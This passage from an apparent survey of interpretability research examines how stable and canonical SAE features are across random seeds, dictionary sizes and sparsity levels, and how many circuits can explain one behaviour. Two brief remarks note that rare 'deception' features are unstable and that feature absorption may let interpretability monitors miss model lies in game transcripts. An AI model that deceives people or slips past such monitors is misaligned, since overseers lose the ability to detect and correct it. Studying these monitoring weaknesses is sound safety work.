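The variety requirement has two parts. First, no two features may always occur together. If "plural" and "subject" were always active together, with strengths that varied independently, the data would fill the plane they span, and almost any two other directions in that plane would rebuild the data just as sparsely. Second, the strengths of the active features must vary in all k dimensions. Nelson and colleagues had to strengthen this second part after their paper was accepted, when they translated the proofs into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

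Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a related condition that a dictionary must meet to be a local minimum of the penalised loss. Two features that point in similar directions and never switch off at the same time are unstable, because little is lost by merging them. Features are stable if, whenever one is off, the others still cover their full range. Real SAEs met Dorrell's conditions on their training data but increasingly failed them on data sets further from it. Whether a dictionary is the best one therefore depends on both the network and the text a researcher feeds to it.

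### How far the modified SAE helps

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. They first let code entries be negative, keeping the k largest in absolute value, so that the dictionary no longer needs opposite pairs. Next they added a training penalty for violating the approximate isometry property. Finally they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps.

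They tested each version on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions and on activations from the language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2. The table gives two numbers for each pair of training runs. "Directions" is the average cosine similarity of matched columns. "Active features" is the number of features active in both runs on the same input, divided by the number active in either.

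| Version | Synthetic: directions / active features | Pythia-160M: directions / active features | DINOv2: directions / active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 / 0.11 | 0.81 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.52 |
| + negative entries | 0.94 / 0.49 | 0.87 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.52 |
| + isometry penalty | 0.93 / 0.49 | 0.86 / 0.53 | 0.85 / 0.59 |
| + five-step encoder | >0.99 / >0.99 | 0.80 / 0.38 | 0.81 / 0.36 |

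On synthetic data, the full model is almost perfectly stable. On real activations, it reconstructs the activations better than the plain TopK SAE it was meant to improve, but is less stable. For Pythia, the version that allows only negative entries is the most stable. With 40 active features per input, an overlap of 0.40 means about 23 of the 40 match between two runs, and 0.63 means about 31.

Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem comes from the optimisation. Another likely reason is that their SAEs leave 15–18% of the squared length of Pythia's activations unexplained, while the theorem guarantees close agreement only as the error approaches zero.

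### Matching the features of two runs

The order of an SAE's features is arbitrary, so researchers have to match the features of two dictionaries before they can compare the dictionaries. They compute the cosine similarity between every feature direction in one dictionary and every feature direction in the other. The Hungarian algorithm then pairs the features one to one to maximize the average similarity. A simpler method matches each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, which allows two features to share a partner. In practice, the two methods give very similar results.

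One can then report either the average similarity or the share of features above a threshold, and the two can differ widely. If half the pairs are identical and the other half have a similarity of 0.6, the average is 0.8, but only 50% of the features pass the common threshold of 0.7.

That threshold corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Random directions in hundreds of dimensions have cosine similarities far below it, but two features that meet it can still differ in meaning. In the example at the start, "plural" and "plural subject" have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and would count as the same feature.

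### How many features reappear

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of features were shared for an SAE with 131,000 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, and 42% for one with 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M.

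Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap between runs, while longer training increased it.

Many of the unshared features had convincing labels. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automatic label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when the feature was active. The feature paired with it in the other run, with a cosine similarity of 0.10, responded to short character sequences within longer words. So a label can predict a feature's activity well even if the feature exists only because of the random seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful decomposition of the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Barez and colleagues recommend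 similar wording, "one valid approximate decomposition", and ask researchers to report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic. With TopK SAEs of 16,384 features on Pythia-160M, they reached an average similarity of 0.80 between runs. Paulo and Belrose reported a share instead of an average, but this doesn't fully explain the disagreement, since 83% of Song and colleagues' pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Song and colleagues used dictionaries half the size of Paulo and Belrose's on the same model, and took activations from the residual stream instead of an MLP. They also required only the decoder directions to match, and chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency.

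Similarity also varied widely around the average. It averaged 0.51 for features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens and 0.96 for those active more than about 26,700 times. This is a problem for safety work if the features of interest, such as one for deception, are rare.

Paired features that were more similar also tended to have labels closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how alike the paired features' automatic labels were, on a scale from 1 to 10. The most similar pairs averaged 8.3 and the least similar averaged 1.7.

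It is still unclear which kind of SAE is most stable. Song and colleagues ranked TopK above standard SAEs, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Part of the reason may be that Song and colleagues' standard SAEs had many rarely active features, which lowered their average. Training details also matter. For plain TopK SAEs on DINOv2, Nelson and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.84, but Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured 0.54 in *Archetypal SAE*.

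High consistency also doesn't show that a dictionary is right. Principal component analysis returns the same directions every time, even in the earlier case where neither direction matched a feature. Conversely, two accurate runs can disagree. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 columns on data generated from 80 directions. The learned directions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 to each other across runs. When a dictionary has more columns than there are true directions, several different columns can match the same true direction well, and different runs can end up with different ones.

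### Stable and unstable features in GPT-2

Comparing two runs can't distinguish a feature that usually reappears from one that appeared twice by luck. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, therefore trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same residual-stream activations from layer 7 of GPT-2. Each SAE had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. All were trained on a billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

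A feature from one run counted as reappearing in another if that other run contained a direction with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other 95 runs. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The other 38% fell in between.

Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and they more often responded to the surface form of the text, such as punctuation or fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the automatic labels for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. GPT-5 was 88% accurate at predicting from the label alone whether a feature was stable.

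To see how much each group matters, Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen features to zero in the code and rebuilt the activation from the rest. Unstable features are active less often, so they removed four of them for every stable one. Judging by the average frequencies, this more than made up for the difference. Even so, removing unstable features barely affected the reconstruction, while removing stable ones damaged it substantially. The pattern was the same when they inserted the rebuilt activations into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token.

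Most of the SAE's contribution to prediction therefore comes from features that other runs also find. This is reassuring for research on the model's general behaviour. It is weaker reassurance about any single feature, because an average over random selections could hide a few unstable features that matter a great deal on particular inputs.

As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of the dictionary fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Sparser codes were more stable, as the spark condition would suggest. With 32 active features, 5% of the dictionary was unstable, compared with 12% with 80 active features. But the sparser SAE explained only 86% of the variance in the activations, while the denser one explained 90%. Standard SAEs with a penalty were the most stable, with under 1% unstable, but explained only 83–86% of the variance.

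### A choice of basis inside a shared region

An unstable feature might be noise, a direction that one run happened to produce and that corresponds to nothing in the network. Or the runs might find the same region of activation space and differ only in which directions they use within it.

The second case is easy to construct in three dimensions. Suppose one run learns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Each set consists of perpendicular unit vectors and spans the whole space. But no vector in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any in the other, so by the usual threshold, no feature from one run counts as reappearing in the other.

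Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features in GPT-2 occupy a partly distinct region, which is much the same in every run. They computed the subspace that best captured one run's unstable features, and it captured those of other runs almost as well. If each run's unstable features pointed in random directions, a subspace fitted to one run would have no particular advantage on another. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their directions alone, and it worked nearly as well on other runs as on the run it was trained on.

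A small synthetic model shows that this mechanism can produce the pattern. Gerasimov and colleagues generated data in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs approximately recovered the plane itself. Spark explains the difference. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so sparsity can't single out one set of them.

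In GPT-2 the shared region is much larger than a plane. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features spread over 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. It is also easy to rule out totally random directions, because the activations vary more in some directions than in others. Even features that each run picked haphazardly from the data would tend to fall in similar regions. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable feature comes from a choice of basis.

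Where the mechanism does operate, the region is reproducible, so a researcher could test a claim about it again in another run. That run will probably produce different directions inside the region, so a label on one direction would apply only to the original run.

### Concepts that need several dimensions

A shared region could arise because some concepts can't be represented by a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B for sentences that differed only in a day, a colour, a temperature or a similar quantity. The activations lay along smooth curves or surfaces, which they call manifolds. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output also changed gradually,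 so the shape affects what the model does.

An SAE can represent a loop in many ways. If the loop is a circle in a plane, three evenly spaced directions can rebuild every point from non-negative entries, and rotating all three by any angle works just as well. After a rotation of 60 degrees, no direction has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any of the originals. If the circle represents the days of the week, a feature that peaked on Monday would now peak around Tuesday. A larger dictionary could instead have one feature for each day. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the instability of SAEs across runs can arise from such equally valid choices.

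All five kinds of SAE tested spread each manifold over many partly redundant features, each active on a limited stretch of it, rather than representing it compactly. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so activate every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Someone who read the activating examples for just one of the last-digit features might label it "years ending in 7" and miss that it is part of a representation of time.

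Bhalla and colleagues therefore want researchers to interpret groups of features. Directions that represent the same concept need not be similar, so the team grouped features by which ones tend to be active together or to exclude each other. This unsupervised method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements. The team considers grouping a workaround, because features that help represent several concepts obscure these patterns of activity.

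### Anchoring the dictionary to the data

Another response is to restrict which directions an SAE can learn. Fel and colleagues' archetypal SAE requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to one. The directions therefore lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every activation. An ordinary SAE can place a direction anywhere, including where the network never produces activations.

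Averaging hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so Fel and colleagues first group them into 32,000 clusters and take averages of the cluster centres. A relaxed version also lets each direction move slightly outside the hull. On DINOv2, with 2,000 features, the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.93 between runs, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%).

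They also tested whether the features were the right ones, using collages of four known objects. For each object, they looked for the single feature that best indicated whether it was present. On DINOv2's activations, the relaxed archetypal SAE averaged about 94% accuracy and the TopK SAE about 81%. This accuracy matters more than the stability figure because a constraint can make a method repeatable without making it correct.

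Part of the stability may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' pseudocode, the cluster centres stay fixed during training and each dictionary direction starts at one of them. Two runs that use the same centres therefore begin with the same dictionary, whereas ordinary SAEs begin with different random ones. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about an earlier study that found closely matching features in SAEs from different layers of Gemma 2, because the developers had initialised all the SAEs with the same seed.

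The archetypal dictionary also contains almost parallel directions. The highest cosine similarity between any two was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the TopK SAE. By the isometry bound, a pair that close can amplify a reconstruction error about six times in the code, so two runs could learn the same dictionary and still differ in which features are active. Fel and colleagues measured the stability of the directions, but not of the codes.

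Gerasimov and colleagues instead got a stable dictionary by pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates, and keeping the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief training from that starting point, the dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. But with further training, some of its features moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that these less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

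## How dictionary size changes the features found

The features an SAE finds depend on its dictionary size as well as its random seed. Researchers choose that size, and a larger dictionary doesn't simply add new features to those of a smaller one.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer language model. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. The dictionary with 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters within base64 and another mostly to digits. The third had no obvious pattern, but when the team decoded the strings that activated it most, they found ordinary text. The dictionary with 16,384 features had many more base64 features. The team called this feature splitting.

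The letter and digit features favour largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives other digits much less weight. This fits the model's tokenizer, which joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token rarely follows another. The finer features therefore describe a distinction that the model uses and the label "base64" leaves out. A researcher who stopped at 512 features would have seen nothing wrong with that label, and one who stops at 4,096 or 16,384 could miss a similar problem.

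Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries return coarser versions of them. A small dictionary would then be a fair summary of a large one, and the choice of size would matter little. But they also saw some features merge as the dictionary grew, so the larger dictionary did more than divide the smaller one's features into finer ones.

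### New features and rewritten ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any dictionary size gives the real units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call stitching.

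An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of contributions from its active features, so one can add a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the sum now includes it twice. In that case, one can replace the smaller SAE's similar features with the new one.

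Testing every combination would take too long, so Leask and colleagues used a shortcut. They counted a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, because adding such features usually lowered the error. (For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that worked was 0.4.)

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new relative to the SAE with 768 features. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its squared error by almost 10%, about half of the difference in error between the two SAEs. One of the new features responded to the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of features had a counterpart, so random variation explains few of the new ones.

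The other 879 features mostly represented the same information as the smaller SAE, but with fewer features active at a time. A larger dictionary therefore fills gaps, which is a reason to prefer it. It also describes the rest more sparsely, which may or may not bring the description closer to the network's own units.

### Features made of other features

Some rewritten features resembled several features of the smaller SAE. Sparsity can produce such combinations, as in the earlier "plural subject" example, and a larger dictionary can hold more of them. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time, while nine combined features, such as "blue square", can do so with only one active. A dictionary large enough to hold all nine may learn them even if the network computes colour and shape separately.

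To look for combinations in GPT-2, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their SAEs. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction using about four from a dictionary of only 2,304. It split the feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The directions for the rugby feature included ones for sports, Ireland, and words starting with R.

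These parts carry information about the features. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the feature's own label from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. The parts also resembled the features of a similarly small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations.

However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. A meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary whose size researchers choose, and "famous people" might split again in a larger one. The experiment is good evidence that "Einstein" isn't atomic, but it doesn't establish what the atomic units are. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use the one that suits the task.

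### Why "starts with S" misses "short"

Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A researcher can use the two features separately, or together to cover the letter in either form. The paper focuses on a worse problem called feature absorption, in which a general feature seems to keep its meaning but stops responding to particular cases.

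Chanin and colleagues studied first letters because a token's first letter is easy to check. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to name the first letters of words and trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations. They then looked for the matching features in Gemma Scope, a published collection of SAEs for the model.

In one SAE at layer 3, feature 6510 appeared to represent "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, was 0.81 out of a possible 1. But the feature did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word and the probe classified it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", was active instead.

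Feature 1085 carried the information about the letter instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of feature 6510's, but on "short" it was about five times as active as feature 6510 is on other words. It therefore contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

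This arrangement lowers the sparsity penalty. Let s and w be perpendicular directions of length one, with s for "starts with S" and w for the word "short". The activation is s + w for "short" and s for other words that start with S. Replacing w in the dictionary with the combined direction (s + w)/√2 lowers the penalty for "short" from 2 to about 1.41, just as "plural subject" did, and the reconstruction stays exact. But the "starts with S" feature must now be 0 on "short". Its encoder does this by subtracting the amount of w in the activation, which gives 1 on other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short".

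If 9% of tokens are other S words and 1% are "short", absorption lowers the average penalty from 0.11 to about 0.104. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the combined column may be longer than one, which lowers the penalty for "short" to 1. They also found absorption in TopK SAEs, where it frees one of the k entries to represent something else.

Absorption requires a hierarchy, in which one feature is active only if another is. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on data with four known features, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature could occur only with another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one. When the general feature's strength varied somewhat, absorption became partial. On one input, for example, the general feature's activity was 0.22 instead of 1.

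The label "starts with S" would look right for feature 6510 because people write labels from the inputs that activate a feature. Those inputs do start with S, but "short" never appears among them. The errors are predictable because they occur in cases that have their own features. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 features had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own feature.

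Absorption is a particular problem for monitoring. If a dictionary has separate features for the most familiar kinds of deception, its general "deception" feature may not activate on those kinds. This could be another reason features with such labels missed most of the lies in the game transcripts described earlier.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

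### Too few active features

A researcher has to choose both the dictionary size and the sparsity, or how many features may be active on an average token. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that there is a correct sparsity, although researchers usually treat the choice as a trade-off between sparsity and accuracy with no right answer. They argue that an SAE with too few active features mixes features that tend to occur together.

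A made-up example shows why. Suppose an SAE may use only one feature per input. "Plural" is always present and "subject" is present in 20% of cases, so the activation is (1, 0) in 80% of cases and (1, 1) in the rest. With the correct "plural" direction, (1, 0), the average squared error is 0.20, all from the (1, 1) inputs. Tilting the direction 13 degrees towards "subject" adds a small error on the (1, 0) inputs but lowers the average to about 0.15, so the SAE reconstructs activations better with a direction that no longer represents "plural" alone.

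Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same in synthetic data with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with 11 active features recovered them exactly. When they allowed only 5, every feature the SAE learned was a mixture of the known ones, but its error was lower than that of the correct dictionary under the same limit (2.73 compared with 4.88). They also proved that when the limit is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a negative sign. A feature for French poetry might therefore contain a small negative component of the feature for "Harry Potter".

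SAEs are usually compared by their error at a given sparsity, with lower error considered better. If that sparsity allows fewer active features than the right number, this comparison would favor another dictionary over a perfect one. Allowing too many active features also causes mixing, but many features in the synthetic data remained unmixed.

Nobody knows the right number of active features for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since directions that mix some of the same features are similar. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features. SAEs near that number also performed best on a benchmark of more than 100 classification tasks. Many published SAEs use fewer than 100. Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2 used 35–44, so part of the combining they found could come from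 sparsity rather than dictionary size, although the right number for a smaller model may well be lower.

But 200 is not a firm target. In Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues got the cleanest first-letter features with 25–50 features active in the earlier layers and 50–100 in the later ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that a single setting can be too high for some features and too low for others. In GPT-2, sparser codes were more stable across random seeds, so a researcher who selects for stability may end up with features that are consistent across seeds but still mixed.

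### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann and colleagues tried to keep general features intact by changing the training objective. Their Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. In the version for Gemma 2 2B, the first 2,048 features have to rebuild the activation on their own, as do the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the five errors.

Suppose "female words" is among the first 2,048 features and "Lily" comes later. The smallest dictionary must reconstruct the activation for the word "Lily" without the "Lily" feature, so its error would rise if "female words" were inactive there. Training therefore favors keeping the general feature active.

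With 40 active features per token, the nested SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an otherwise similar SAE without nesting. It needed one feature on average for each first letter, instead of three. But it explained slightly less of the variance (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

Nesting only partly solves these problems. A meta-SAE still explained 42% of the variance in the directions, compared with 55% without nesting. On models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers know which features of the board to look for, Matryoshka SAEs did no better than other kinds. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also concludes that nesting leaves some problems unsolved, and looks for ways to reduce the remaining redundancy.

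Nesting also requires the researcher to choose where each dictionary ends. Absorption was worse with three levels than with five. It was slightly better with ten, but automatic labels then predicted the features' activity much less well. A feature's place in the hierarchy may therefore depend partly on that choice.

### The case for atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the strongest reply to these doubts. It argues that a network can have a single true set of features even if SAEs of different sizes find different features, because a small or overly sparse SAE has to merge features that a better one would separate.

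Their theory makes the strong assumption that every activation is exactly Az, where A is a fixed dictionary of M directions, called atoms, and z is a non-negative code with at most K active entries. A must also satisfy one side of the isometry condition, so that the activation determines the code.

Earlier uniqueness theorems compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Peng and colleagues let both vary. They assume that every set of K atoms occurs together, in sufficiently varied strengths. Then, for any dictionary that also rebuilds every activation exactly and meets the isometry condition:

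- It can't manage with fewer than K active features.
- If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K active features on some input.
- If it has M directions and needs K active features, it is A itself, apart from the order of the columns.

They explain the idea with an analogy to vocabulary. Somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree", which saves a word in each description. But to describe a tree standing alone, they would need a second new word and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". This vocabulary is the same size as "tree" and "sidewalk", but it needs two words for a lone tree instead of one. The case for the ordinary words gets stronger as the scenes become more varied.

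In Leask and colleagues' example of coloured shapes, the nine combined features need only one active entry where the six simple ones need two. This does not contradict the theorem, because "blue" and "square" always occur at the same strengths in the example. If their strengths varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not rebuild every activation. The disagreement is therefore partly about how freely the strengths of related features vary in real networks, which researchers could measure.

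### What larger dictionaries should recover

Real SAEs probably have fewer features than the network has atoms, and they reconstruct activations only approximately. For such SAEs, Peng and colleagues' second theorem guarantees that an SAE with m features recovers any atom that is common enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. As the SAE grows, the guarantee covers more atoms, starting with the most common.

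The guarantee is weak for SAEs of realistic size. For instance, if an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of m, the number of SAE features. For an SAE with 4,096 features, that number is 64 times an unknown constant. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than is guaranteed.

The theorem also assumes that the number of active features matches the network's K, that training comes close to the lowest possible error, and that for any two atoms, each is sometimes active without the other. The last assumption fails for hierarchies, since "short" never occurs without "starts with S". A third theorem covers simple hierarchies of one parent and two children, and predicts that a large enough SAE has a feature for each of the three.

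This conflicts with the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two results make different assumptions about strengths. Absorption works if the parent is always at least as strong as the child. Suppose instead that "starts with S" has strength 1 and "short" has strength 2. The activation is then s + 2w = 2(s + w) − s, so the absorbed dictionary would need a negative coefficient on s, which an ordinary SAE doesn't allow. Peng and colleagues assume that a child can be stronger than its parent, which rules out exact absorption.

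The theory also explains why parent features disappear in SAEs of intermediate size. Suppose a network has atoms for "pet", "dog" and "cat". An SAE with room for only one feature learns a general pet feature. With room for two, it learns one feature for "pet and dog" and another for "pet and cat", so no feature responds to all pets. With room for three, it can learn all three atoms, including the general pet feature.

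### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector for search or comparison. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, and raised the number of active features from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the largest.

If small SAEs recover common atoms, larger SAEs should recover them too. Peng and colleagues compared the feature directions of SAEs of different sizes for two models, one of them from Google. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73% of features for the Google model and 69% for the other model had a match in every larger SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When they compared when the features were active instead, the shares were 60% and 66%.

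SAEs trained on different texts should also share the atoms that are common in both. For SAEs with 16,384 features trained on five different collections of text, including one drawn from Wikipedia and one without it, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, at most 15% matched. Similar data therefore does not produce this much overlap with every method, though principal components are an easy baseline to beat because they depend heavily on how the variance in the data is distributed.

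The third prediction is that lost parent features return. The clearest example is a feature for words starting with "a" in the Google model. The table gives the percentage of words on which the feature was active for each of three longer prefixes.

| SAE size | Words with "ab" | Words with "ap" | Words with "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

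The example also shows a weakness in matching features by direction. The "a" feature in the middle row points almost the same way as the one in the largest SAE and would easily count as a match, even though it misses most of the words the label covers. So 70% probably overestimates the share of labels that would carry over from one size to another.

The parent feature's return also has two possible causes, because the largest SAE had both more features and more active ones. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest, the dip at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too much sparsity. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, but it makes the example weaker evidence for the effect of size itself. Averaged over sets of prefixes, cities and species, SAEs did recover both general and specific features best at the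 two largest sizes.

These results do not yet establish that atomic features exist in the models used in most interpretability research. An embedding is a model's final output, so these experiments could not test whether later layers use the features as units. Peng and colleagues say their own predictions should be tested next on residual streams, which Leask and colleagues and Chanin and colleagues studied. One could train very large SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with several hundred active features per token and see whether the "starts with S" feature is active on "short".

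## Many circuits and algorithms for the same behaviour

Even if researchers agreed on one dictionary of features, they would still have to work out how the network combines them. Researchers use circuits to explain this, but a network can contain many circuits that produce the same behaviour, and a single circuit can fit many algorithms. Méloux and colleagues counted these circuits and algorithms in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed logical functions such as XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

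### Two formulas for XOR

One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, including these two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

| A | B | A or B | A and B | A and not B | B and not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas give the last column, but through different intermediate steps, so they conflict as accounts of what a network computes. A researcher with the first formula in mind would look for components to label "at least one" and "both", while a researcher with the second would look for components to label "only A" and "only B".

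A made-up network with four hidden neurons is large enough to contain both. The ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged.

- h1 = ReLU(A + B)
- h2 = ReLU(A + B − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(A − B)
- h4 = ReLU(B − A)

The output is ½h1 − h2 + ½h3 + ½h4, and the network answers "true" if this is more than ¼. The output is 1 when exactly one input is true and 0 otherwise, so the network computes XOR. If you remove h3 and h4, the output is ½ or 0 and the answers stay correct, with h1 and h2 acting as "at least one" and "both". If you remove h1 and h2 instead, they also stay correct, with h3 and h4 acting as "only A" and "only B". Six of the 16 subsets of these neurons compute XOR.

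### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies for explaining a network. In one, "where-then-what", a researcher first finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets its parts. They call such an explanation perfect if the circuit makes no errors and its neurons' activations consistently match the truth values of the proposed logic gates.

In the "what-then-where" approach, the researcher starts with an algorithm and searches the network for places that could hold its variables. The explanation is perfect if every interchange intervention has the effect the algorithm predicts.

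Neither strategy led to a single answer. In a small network trained on XOR, one strategy found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent gate interpretations each, or about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation. The other started from only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings.

A large count may overstate the number of serious disagreements, because some of the alternatives may differ only in their labels. For example, if a researcher reads a low value of h2 as "true", "both" becomes "not both" and the next gate changes to match, but the computation is the same. The two formulas for XOR differ by more than this kind of relabelling.

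Interchange interventions are the stricter test because they create combinations of values that no ordinary input produces. For example, we can run the made-up network on the input (0, 1) but set h1 to 0, the value it has on (0, 0). According to the first formula, the output should now be "false", because "at least one" is false. But h4 still contributes ½, so the network outputs "true". This explanation of the whole network therefore fails the test, although the circuit of h1 and h2 makes no errors. In the trained network, 159 mappings passed tests like this.

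The number of valid explanations grew steeply with the size of the network. Longer training, noise during training and training on several functions at once did not make the explanation unique. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that classifies images of digits.

Choosing the sparsest circuit doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. In the made-up network, the two smallest circuits (h1 with h2, and h3 with h4) are the same size but lead to different labels. Even when there is no tie, the chosen circuit can have many interpretations, and the trained network had hundreds per circuit. A small circuit may also omit much of what the network does. Both halves of the made-up network contribute to every "true" answer, so an explanation that mentions only one half is incomplete.

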